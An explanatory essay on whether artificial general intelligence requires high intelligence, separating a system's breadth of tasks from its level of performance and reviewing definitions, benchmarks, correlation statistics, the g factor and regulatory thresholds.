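# Does Artificial General Intelligence Require High Intelligence?

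## What does the question ask?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, works in one domain or a few. People commonly place both on a single scale of intelligence, with narrow systems below human beings, AGI at about the human level and superintelligence above it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model and reject it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. If the linear model is right, a very general system must be fairly intelligent. The alternative is that the marks of general intelligence, such as handling many kinds of task and learning new ones, depend rather little on how intelligent a system is by a strict measure.

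Suppose one chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else, while a simple assistant does several hundred easy things, such as setting timers, converting currencies, filing receipts and finding train times. Which is closer to AGI? The chess program does something much harder than anything the assistant does, but the assistant does far more kinds of thing, so a single scale gives no clear way to rank them. In practice, people who use such a scale tend to rank systems by the range of tasks they can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that narrow AI ranks below humans even when it outperforms them at some tasks, because it can do so few.

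### Breadth, level and the AGI traits

Breadth, or generality, is how many different kinds of task a system can handle. Level, or capability, is how hard those tasks are. These definitions don't specify what counts as one kind of task or for whom the tasks are hard, but they are enough to describe the two systems. The chess program has a very high level and almost no breadth, while the assistant has a low level and a fair amount of breadth.

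The assistant's breadth may not be of the right kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel classify voice assistants such as Siri as narrow AI, along with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because neither can do much outside its intended range. One could attribute Siri's narrowness to its short list of tasks, but the list was also fixed, which is a separate limitation.

Skill breadth is the range of tasks a system can already do, and learning breadth is the range of new tasks it can learn to do. An assistant with 500 built-in skills and no way to acquire another has plenty of skill breadth but no learning breadth, whereas a newborn child can do very little but can learn a great deal. *What is Meant by AGI?*, by the computer scientist Bowen Xu (2024), finds that researchers use the word "general" in both senses. Some mean the ability to solve many problems, and others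 mean the ability to solve problems that the developers did not set in advance. Xu considers each necessary for general intelligence but neither sufficient. He also points out that a system that can adapt to an open environment, where nobody has fixed the problems beforehand, can learn to do a wide range of tasks. But a system can do a wide range of tasks without having learned anything, if programmers supplied every solution.

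Recent surveys of AGI definitions make much the same distinction. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates "task-breadth" from "task-transfer" definitions and objects that task-breadth definitions count a system's outputs but not the resources needed to produce them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions by whether they stress existing ability or adaptation, and notes that the adaptive ones have a natural measure in how fast a system adapts to a new task.

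Skill breadth and learning breadth are two of the five AGI traits, the observable behaviours that people take as signs of general intelligence. A third is transfer between domains, where learning something in one area helps in another. A system that learned every new task from scratch could have learning breadth without transfer. The other two traits are planning, which is choosing steps in advance by their expected results, and the sustained pursuit of goals, which is working toward the same end for a long time and despite obstacles. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry from the engineers' association, gives a similar list: acquiring new skills efficiently, reasoning about unfamiliar situations and carrying knowledge from one setting to another.

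These traits don't necessarily occur together. A chess program plans extremely well, but only in chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that some cognitive abilities conflict with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Gopnik concludes that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines. That seems stronger than her example supports, since some minds can still be broader than others even if two abilities conflict. But the possibility of such conflicts is a good reason to check each trait separately.

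### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" already covered both the breadth and the level of a system's abilities. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) described AI systems that would equal or surpass the human brain in speed and complexity, reason with general knowledge, and be able to replace a person at almost any stage of industrial or military work. He added that these systems need not be conscious or have any ability their work did not require.

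Hardly anyone adopted the phrase, and it was later invented again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post from August 2011, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel objected to the obvious existing term, "strong AI", because its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd description of the chess computer Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" in a separate debate about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

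The new term set its users' aim apart from most AI research at the time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative for everyone else's research, some of which later proved useful to the broader aim. On either account, the complaint was that the research was narrow, not that its systems performed badly at their tasks. Deep Blue, for example, was narrow but played chess well. Goertzel remarks that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others, and that he had published a formal definition separating "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence".

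### Low intelligence and no intelligence

The question whether AGI requires high intelligence has two readings. On the low-intelligence reading, the question is whether a system with only a little intelligence can still be general. An example would be an assistant that could learn almost any office job but would do each one only about as well as a weak trainee.

Whether that assistant would count as AGI depends partly on the definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the philosopher Susan Schneider distinguishes "strict AGI" from a looser sense of the term. Strict AGI must be behaviourally indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks, so the definition sets its level of intelligence. In the looser sense, general intelligence is the opposite of narrow intelligence, and many beings have it to some degree. Current definitions differ over whether they set a level, and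 some grade it separately from generality. For example, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework treats performance and generality as distinct axes. The low-intelligence reading is a real question only under definitions that don't fix the level.

On the no-intelligence reading, the question is whether a system with no intelligence at all, in some strict sense, could still behave as a general intelligence would. Xu takes it as an axiom that a system that cannot learn is not intelligent, so a calculator has no intelligence, and neither does a brute-force search program, however hard the problems it solves. Xu also accepts the consequence that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence while it is training and none when people test it afterwards. On this view, many systems have skill breadth without intelligence,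 but by definition none can have real learning breadth without it. Someone who locates intelligence in understanding or consciousness will draw the line elsewhere, so an answer on this reading is only as sound as its definition of intelligence.

### Three strengths of the independence claim

People who say that breadth and level are independent could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that breadth and level of intelligence are separable in principle, meaning that neither implies the other by definition. Testing this claim involves checking whether one can describe a broad system with a low level of intelligence without contradiction, and whether a proposed measure of intelligence already includes breadth, as some formal measures may. Both are questions for conceptual analysis, and no experiment could settle them.

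A stronger claim is that breadth and level are separable in a single case, meaning that at least one real system is high on one and low on the other. Deep Blue had a high level and hardly any breadth, which establishes the claim in one direction. Whether AGI requires high intelligence depends on the opposite direction. One sound example of an animal, a person or a machine that is broad at a low level would refute the requirement. Any dispute would then be about whether the example was really broad and whether its level was really low.

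The strongest claim is that breadth and level are statistically independent across systems, so knowing a system's level does not help predict its breadth. To support it, researchers would need to measure breadth and level separately in a large and varied set of systems and find no relationship between them. Such a set is hard to assemble. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that human intelligence is the only case of general intelligence available for study, and nobody can compute a correlation from one case. If generality comes in degrees, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold, then other animals and existing AI systems also count as data, and the set is easier to assemble. On the no-intelligence reading, the statistical claim does not arise, because every system in question has the same level of intelligence, zero.

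Someone can deny that AGI requires high intelligence while accepting that breadth and level of intelligence are correlated. The two might go together in almost every system anyone ever builds, even if breadth does not require a high level.

### Correlation, height and weight

A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose five pupils take two tests.

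| Pupil | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

The mean of each test is 3. Subtracting 3 from each pupil's two scores and multiplying the results gives 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, a total of 8. This total is then divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, which reflects how spread out the scores are. Here that is √(10 × 10) = 10, so r = 0.8. The square of r, here 64%, is the share of the variation in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

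In the school data that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, so English marks predict 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, of the variation in French marks. Writers sometimes forget to square the correlation and give the figure as 67%.

Two traits can be separable in principle and still be correlated, as height and weight are. They are different concepts, since each can be defined without mentioning the other, and they separate in individual cases, since some people are tall and light. Yet *A New Body Shape Index Predicts Mortality Hazard* (Krakauer and Krakauer, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.452 between them in a survey sample of 14,105 American adults, which means height accounts for about 20% of the variation in weight. When people are compared with others of the same age and sex, the correlation falls to 0.380, and height accounts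 for about 14% of the variation.

The same data show that the implication also fails in the other direction, since one quantity can be part of another's definition and have almost no correlation with it. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, but its correlation with height in the sample was −0.040. A correlation near zero does not prove independence either. Krakauer and Krakauer found almost no relation between body mass index and the death rate when they used a straight-line model, although death rates were higher among both the lightest and the heaviest people for their height. A study of breadth and level would have to look at the whole pattern as well as the coefficient.

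### The general factor

Psychologists had used "general intelligence" in a different sense for about a century before the term AGI appeared. Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that a single general factor, g, explained the shared variation.

Three of his subjects illustrate the arithmetic. French correlated at 0.67 with both English and mathematics, and English correlated at 0.64 with mathematics. Suppose that one hidden factor correlates at 0.84 with French and at 0.80 with each of the other two. If nothing else connects the subjects, the correlation between any pair should equal the product of their correlations with the factor. Since 0.84 × 0.80 is about 0.67 and 0.80 × 0.80 is 0.64, the single factor reproduces all three correlations. The average of the squares of its correlations with the subjects is about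 0.66, so it accounts for about 66% of the variation in marks. The fit proves little, because a one-factor model can hardly fail to match three correlations. With larger sets of tests, psychologists found that they needed narrower factors as well.

A factor of this kind is a summary, and it may or may not correspond to a cause. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a supposed single capacity that produces it. The regularity is well established, and the leading component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human test batteries. The existence of the single capacity is disputed. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate even without a central ability if each draws on an overlapping sample of many small, separate abilities.

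Whatever its cause, g describes a population and not an individual, because it is computed entirely from differences between people. If every pupil scored twenty marks higher in every subject, g would not change. It could not be computed from one pupil's scores. A pupil can rank high or low on g relative to others, but g is not a component that could be found by studying that pupil alone.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether the pattern of correlations between people also holds within each person. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 complete nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days over six months, then compared correlations across people with correlations across each person's days. The structures varied from person to person and differed greatly from the usual one between people,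 and g was much less prominent within individuals. This is not very surprising, because genes and schooling differ between people but hardly change in one person from day to day. Daily variation is only one kind of evidence about how a mind works, but the result does count against treating g as a description of how any one person's mind is organized.

Goertzel thought one strength of the name AGI was that it recalls the g factor. This can cause confusion, because in psychology, as Krakauer puts it, general intelligence describes correlations between abilities "and not simply the number of abilities". A species whose members could do only three things might show a very strong g, if those who were good at one were also good at the other two. A single AI system also has no g of its own. Researchers can compute one across many AI models, but those models are not a natural population like Spearman's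 pupils. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so the early ones do badly on everything and the later ones do well on everything, which by itself raises the correlations.

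## Do definitions of AGI ask for breadth, level or both?

Most definitions of AGI state how wide a range of tasks a system must handle and how well it must handle them. Some set no minimum level of performance, while others require a system to beat the best human experts. Under the strictest definitions, a high level of performance is part of what "AGI" means.

### Definitions in a sentence

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier accounts of AGI or something close to it, then proposes its own scheme. The table shows what six of the earlier accounts require in breadth and in level.

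| Definition | Breadth | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel (from 2001) | The cognitive tasks people can typically do | Enough to do them; which people is left open |
| Murray Shanahan (2015) | Able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human | None stated |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans |
| Gary Marcus (2022) | "Flexible and general" | Resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's |
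| Mustafa Suleyman (2023) | Complex tasks with many steps in the open world | Enough to turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023) | Many topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input | None stated |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs, because generality is the key property and those models had enough of it. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that it must come with some measure of performance. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics but is often wrong is not yet general enough. Part of this disagreement is about reliability rather than difficulty. "Performance" covers both the weakness of a system that gets one easy sum in five wrong and that of a system that does easy sums perfectly but cannot do hard ones.

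The breadth requirement also depends on which tasks count. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that these choices reflect the values of the people making them. OpenAI's charter counts work that earns money. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The same system could therefore count as more or less broad, depending on whose list of tasks people use.

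Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe an older proposal that comes close to measuring breadth alone. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test still depends on level, because some jobs, such as surgery, take great skill to do even acceptably. A system that could do only the easier half of the jobs would score 50%, however versatile it was within that half.

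### The two-axis table

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, rate performance and generality separately. At Level 1, "Emerging", a system performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and a Level 5, "Superhuman", system outperforms every human. On the generality scale, "narrow" systems do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system therefore needs some learning breadth as well as skill breadth.

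Morris and colleagues classify AI systems in a table by both level and breadth. In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI", the lowest general category, and left every higher general category empty. They classed Siri and Alexa as "Competent Narrow AI". In this table, Siri had a higher level than ChatGPT but much less breadth, which no single scale could express. "Emerging AGI" includes systems that are general at the level of an unskilled person, so if the label is taken literally, AGI does not require a high level. However, Morris and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier definitions, including those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman. They match OpenAI's definition to "Virtuoso AGI", two rows higher.

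The axes are not fully independent, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Raising the target can only narrow a given system's range or leave it unchanged. The chatbots of 2023, for example, wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but did most other things at an Emerging one, so they appear twice in the table, as general systems in the first row and as narrow systems in the second. A claim about breadth is therefore incomplete unless it states the level of performance, though that level need not be high.

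### Degrees of generality

Classifying AI systems as either narrow or general forces everything between a Go program and a human being into one of two categories. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rejects this binary, arguing that anyone trying to forecast a system's impact needs to know how general it is. The paper proposes five degrees of generality above zero. A first-degree system can master one task, such as a single game. The second degree covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games, and the third covers several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities. A fourth-degree system can work in most human cognitive domains, and a fifth-degree system can work in all of them.

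They rate four systems on this scale and on three others: autonomy, goal complexity, and efficacy, which is a system's power to change its surroundings.

| System | Generality | Goal complexity | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

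The Waymo car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but pursues more complex goals with less supervision, so in these ratings a system with less breadth can score higher on the pursuit of goals. The two language models have the same generality, although Claude is one degree higher on everything else. Two researchers made these judgements about four systems that they picked to illustrate the method, so the ratings support separability in a single case but can't be used to assess statistical independence. The definitions also depend a little on level, because the first two degrees require "mastery". This makes it unclear where a program that plays only Go, and plays it badly, belongs on the scale.

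In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) give five dimensions for judging AI agents, which include learning, autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, but not generality.

### Ten domains and a score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both "versatility" and "proficiency", which correspond to breadth and level. To make this measurable, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of mental abilities that psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to many different tests. They adapt the tests that psychologists give to people and award up to ten points for each ability, with a total of 100 counting as AGI. As Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, one improvement on the two-axis table is that a list of abilities replaces the vague phrase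 "a wide range" of tasks.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
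| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scoring favours breadth. No domain can contribute more than ten points, so a system gains nothing from being better at mathematics than the test requires, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights for this reason. They describe the systems of 2025 as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks. But the level they require is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test, not just someone with a degree.

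The definition weights the AGI traits very unevenly. Long-term storage of new information, which learning needs in order to last, is worth ten points, while planning is worth one. The definition omits the sustained pursuit of goals, so a system could in principle score 100 without ever pursuing a goal for longer than one test question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and does not make clear whether performing when prompted is enough.

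Definitions also differ on whether to credit workarounds. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, but a user can get some of the same benefit by pasting a whole set of documents into its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give it no credit under storage, because it uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should consider what a system can do, not how it does it. If a workaround succeeded on every task, they would have no reason to give the system a lower score.

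In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores cover only systems from 2025 or earlier. Adam Khoja, a co-author, has forecast a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in a note on Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

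In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues give a different list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then working out what percentage of the adults each system beats on each faculty.

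The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no total score. Breadth is fixed because every system is tested on all ten faculties, and level is the percentile the system reaches on each. Burnell and colleagues do not set a single percentile as the threshold for AGI. They say a system above the median on all ten would likely do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

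The median is a demanding standard when it applies to every faculty at once. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, which raises the share, but if scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, it is still only about one in eleven. Under those assumptions, a definition requiring at least average ability at everything would exclude around nine people in ten, because a person of average ability is typically above average at some things and below average at others.

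Nobody can yet apply the whole framework, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues present are of hypothetical systems. The framework's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists the five faculties most in need of tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These cover learning and planning, both AGI traits.

### Trading level for breadth

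The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues is the arithmetic mean of ten domain scores, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. If there were only two domains, a broad, middling system that scored 50 in both and a narrow, excellent system that scored 100 in one and 0 in the other would both average 50.

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. For the first system it is √(50 × 50) = 50, and for the second it is √(100 × 0) = 0. The narrow system therefore has no general ability by this measure, however good it is in its one domain.

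Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as two points on a continuum. To calculate a score, one chooses a number p, raises each domain score to the power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p:

AGI(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes unevenness more heavily. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest domain score, so a system is only as general as its worst ability. The table adds a third system with scores of 80 and 20.

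| p | (50, 50) | (80, 20) | (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| 0 (geometric) | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 50 | 32 | 0 |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 50 | about 40 | about 12 |

The last row is Fourati's coherence measure. He averages over the whole range because he considers the arithmetic mean too lenient and the harmonic mean too harsh.

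The value of p determines how far a high level in one domain can make up for a lack of breadth. At p = 1, a system that scores 50 in each of two domains can lose 30 points in one and gain 30 in the other without changing its overall score. At p = 0, the same change lowers its overall score from 50 to 40. The right value of p depends on what people want "general" to mean, so no calculation can settle it. Fourati argues for a low p because a very weak ability holds back others that depend on it, as poor working memory holds back reasoning. This argument is reasonable for memory but much weaker for an ability such as rhythm.

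A system cannot score high on any of these means through breadth alone. One that scores 30 in every domain gets 30 whatever the value of p, which is still far from AGI. A system with scores of 60 and 0 has the same arithmetic mean, but its score drops sharply as p falls, while the even system's stays at 30. Fourati therefore recommends looking at the whole curve of scores across values of p, because its height reflects level and its slope reflects how unevenly that level is spread.

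The coherence measure gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24 when applied to the data of Hendrycks and colleagues. (Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58, one point above the published total.) These scores depend heavily on technical choices, including how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean exactly zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid this and reports a geometric mean of 16. If that number were a hundred times smaller, the geometric mean would fall to about 10.

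The other choice is how finely to divide the domains. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing, but its score drops to nearly zero when Fourati takes the geometric mean of the separate auditory skills, because it scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. A tone-deaf person's score would drop in the same way. If the domains are divided finely enough, almost everyone has a zero somewhere, so hardly anyone would count as generally intelligent under a strict version of this measure.

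Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because 24 is a percentage of a human standard and the ARC-AGI-2 results are percentages of puzzles solved, so they could be close by accident.

### Where to set the level

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a commentary in *Nature* that AGI already exists. The Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main arguments and has replies from several philosophers. Chen and his co-authors use a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They hold that any exact threshold is arbitrary but that there are clear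 cases on either side, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. They also argue that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current language models provide, so it is unfair to ask more of machines.

Daniel Story objects that the authors do not keep to their own definition of AGI, which refers to human cognitive tasks. When critics mention tasks that involve a body, the authors dismiss the requirement as human-centred bias. They say that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story answers that such an alien might well be intelligent and still not be an AGI as they define it, since it could not do some of the things that humans do.

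Will Conner makes the related point that the alien example shows at most that the alien is intelligent, whereas the claim at issue is that language models are *generally* intelligent. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The authors reply that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Conner finds this reply far too quick, and it seems to use an example to settle a question that many people dispute. Someone who regards goal pursuit as part of general intelligence will not accept that the oracle is generally intelligent.

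Elisa Freschi discusses the commentary's treatment of learning. The commentary answers the complaint that language models need vastly more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but a system that learns ten times faster can pick up many more skills in the same time, so learning efficiency matters for breadth even if it doesn't matter for the level of any one skill. François Chollet's formal measure of intelligence is built around this efficiency. Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that humans have general intelligence, and doubts that Alan Turing would have made it as readily as the commentary supposes.

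Most people assume that human beings are the standard example of general intelligence. If they are, then a definition of AGI that most human beings don't meet must be wrong, which is an argument against many of the stricter definitions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records an obvious example, on which AGI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. A less obvious example is "anything a human can do", which sounds like an ordinary standard but covers everything that any human can do, including proving deep theorems and writing great novels, and no single person can do all of that.

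The main reply is that people have for years used the term for a system that would transform science and the economy, not for an artificial average person. People with rare abilities produced much of what humanity has achieved, so a system without such abilities would be different and less important.

Both sides have a point, because they want the definition for different purposes. If general intelligence is a property that ordinary people have, the required level must be one they can reach. If "AGI" marks the point at which AI has certain large effects, most people need not qualify. But in that case the definition requires a high level because of those effects, not because of generality, so it doesn't support the idea that a broad system must be highly intelligent.

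### Two schemes that keep the properties apart

In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre requires "full" AGI to do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence, though a large group of experts might have it collectively. He treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each of which can vary independently. "Human-competitive" general-purpose AI does a broad range of tasks at about an average person's level, while "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy.

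Aguirre calls successive levels of general-purpose AI "weak", "partial" and "full" AGI. On his account, a system can therefore be general without being highly intelligent, and whether to call it simply "AGI" is a question about words. He is also sceptical of "human level" as a standard, since people differ greatly and their abilities are imperfectly correlated. He suggests that the correlations may be quite different in AI systems.

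The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, similarly separates breadth from level. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that supply such models must provide technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Article 51 singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Suppliers of these high-impact models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

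The first test is mainly about breadth, though the word "competently" also requires a modest level of ability. The second is about level, which the Act sets by comparison with other models rather than with people. If a model passes only the first, the Act classes it as general but not especially capable. The second test applies only to general-purpose models, so a narrow model falls into neither class, however capable it is.

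In practice, regulators estimate both breadth and level from the amount of computation used to train a model. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They make an exception for models that pass this threshold but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, because a developer can use a lot of computation to make a model very good at one thing. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

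## Can a system be general without being very intelligent?

Under some definitions of AGI, a system can be general without being very intelligent, but that doesn't show that anyone could build one. People who think it is possible base their arguments on how humans evolved, comparisons with children and mice, and how researchers evaluate language models. The main argument against it is that very different tasks require much the same mental work, so a system that can handle all of them must do that work well.

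### A mind weaker than a human's

One definition based on breadth of learning comes from the *general intelligence* wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The page, originally published on the website Arbital, defines general intelligence as whatever lets humans learn a far greater variety of subjects than chimpanzees can, including subjects humans have no instincts for. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

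The page also gives an argument against treating AGI as another name for human-level AI:

1. People know of only one species with this capacity, their own, so they tend to equate it with the human level of ability.
2. Evolution built up the human mind gradually, so it contains many special abilities, such as running, throwing stones and outwitting other people, in addition to whatever general intelligence requires.
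3. A mind could have whatever general intelligence requires without having all of those special abilities.
4. Such a mind would be weaker than a human's overall but still highly general.

The page presents the last step only as a possibility that nobody can yet rule out. It adds that such a mind need not resemble a person with a disability and might be unlike anything people have seen or imagined.

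This is a good argument that breadth and level of intelligence can be separated in principle, but it doesn't show how low the level could be. A mind somewhat weaker than a human's could still be much stronger than a chimpanzee's, and few people would call it unintelligent. If abilities such as throwing stones account for little of what makes people capable, a mind without them would be almost as intelligent as a person, and the argument would show only a small gap between AGI and human-level AI.

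The weaker mind also loses some skill breadth, since it can do fewer things. But it keeps its learning breadth, and could presumably study how other minds behave and learn to outwit them, much as people learn algebra without an instinct for it.

### A child, a PhD and a mouse

A commenter on *Kaj's shortform feed*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, makes a bolder claim. Someone with a PhD, in this commenter's view, is more intelligent than a child but no more general, and humans are a lot more intelligent than chimpanzees but "hardly more general". Even a mouse has general intelligence:

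1. A mouse constantly predicts what it is about to sense, reacts in real time and learns when its predictions are wrong.
2. It can therefore deal directly with the physical world, whereas a language model works with one specialized kind of data.
3. A mouse's brain is built much like a human's and is mainly smaller, so engineers who had made an artificial mouse could probably enlarge it into something as intelligent as a person.
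4. A mouse therefore already has generality, and lacks only a high level of intelligence.

The comparison between the child and the PhD is wrong about skill breadth. An adult with a PhD can usually drive, cook and fill in a tax return, and a five-year-old can do none of these. The comparison is more plausible about learning breadth, because young children learn quickly and flexibly. But a child is a poor example of low intelligence, since most four-year-olds have learned to speak a language, which no mouse can do.

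The argument about mice has a gap between its third and fourth steps. If engineers could enlarge an artificial mouse into a general intelligence, that would show that its design was suitable for one, not that the mouse was already general. The commenter compares the mouse to a small language model with the same architecture as a large one. But this comparison counts against the conclusion, because small language models fail at many kinds of task that large ones can do, so enlarging a design can widen its range of abilities as well as improve them.

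Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a new kind of task. A mouse can learn its way through a maze, but nobody can teach it algebra. If algebra is a different kind of task, the mouse is narrower than a person, but if it is only a harder version of a task mice already do, the mouse is less capable and no less broad. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, describes humans as able to learn "more complicated and weirder stuff" than mice. "More complicated" refers to level of ability and "weirder" to breadth, and in most real examples the two increase together.

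However, a broad system must still reach some minimum level of ability in each domain. A chicken pecking at a Rubik's cube is not solving it, even badly. Similarly, a system that did no better than chance at every task would have no breadth, because it could not handle any of them. The disagreement is about how high the minimum is.

### Evaluating models without assuming intelligence

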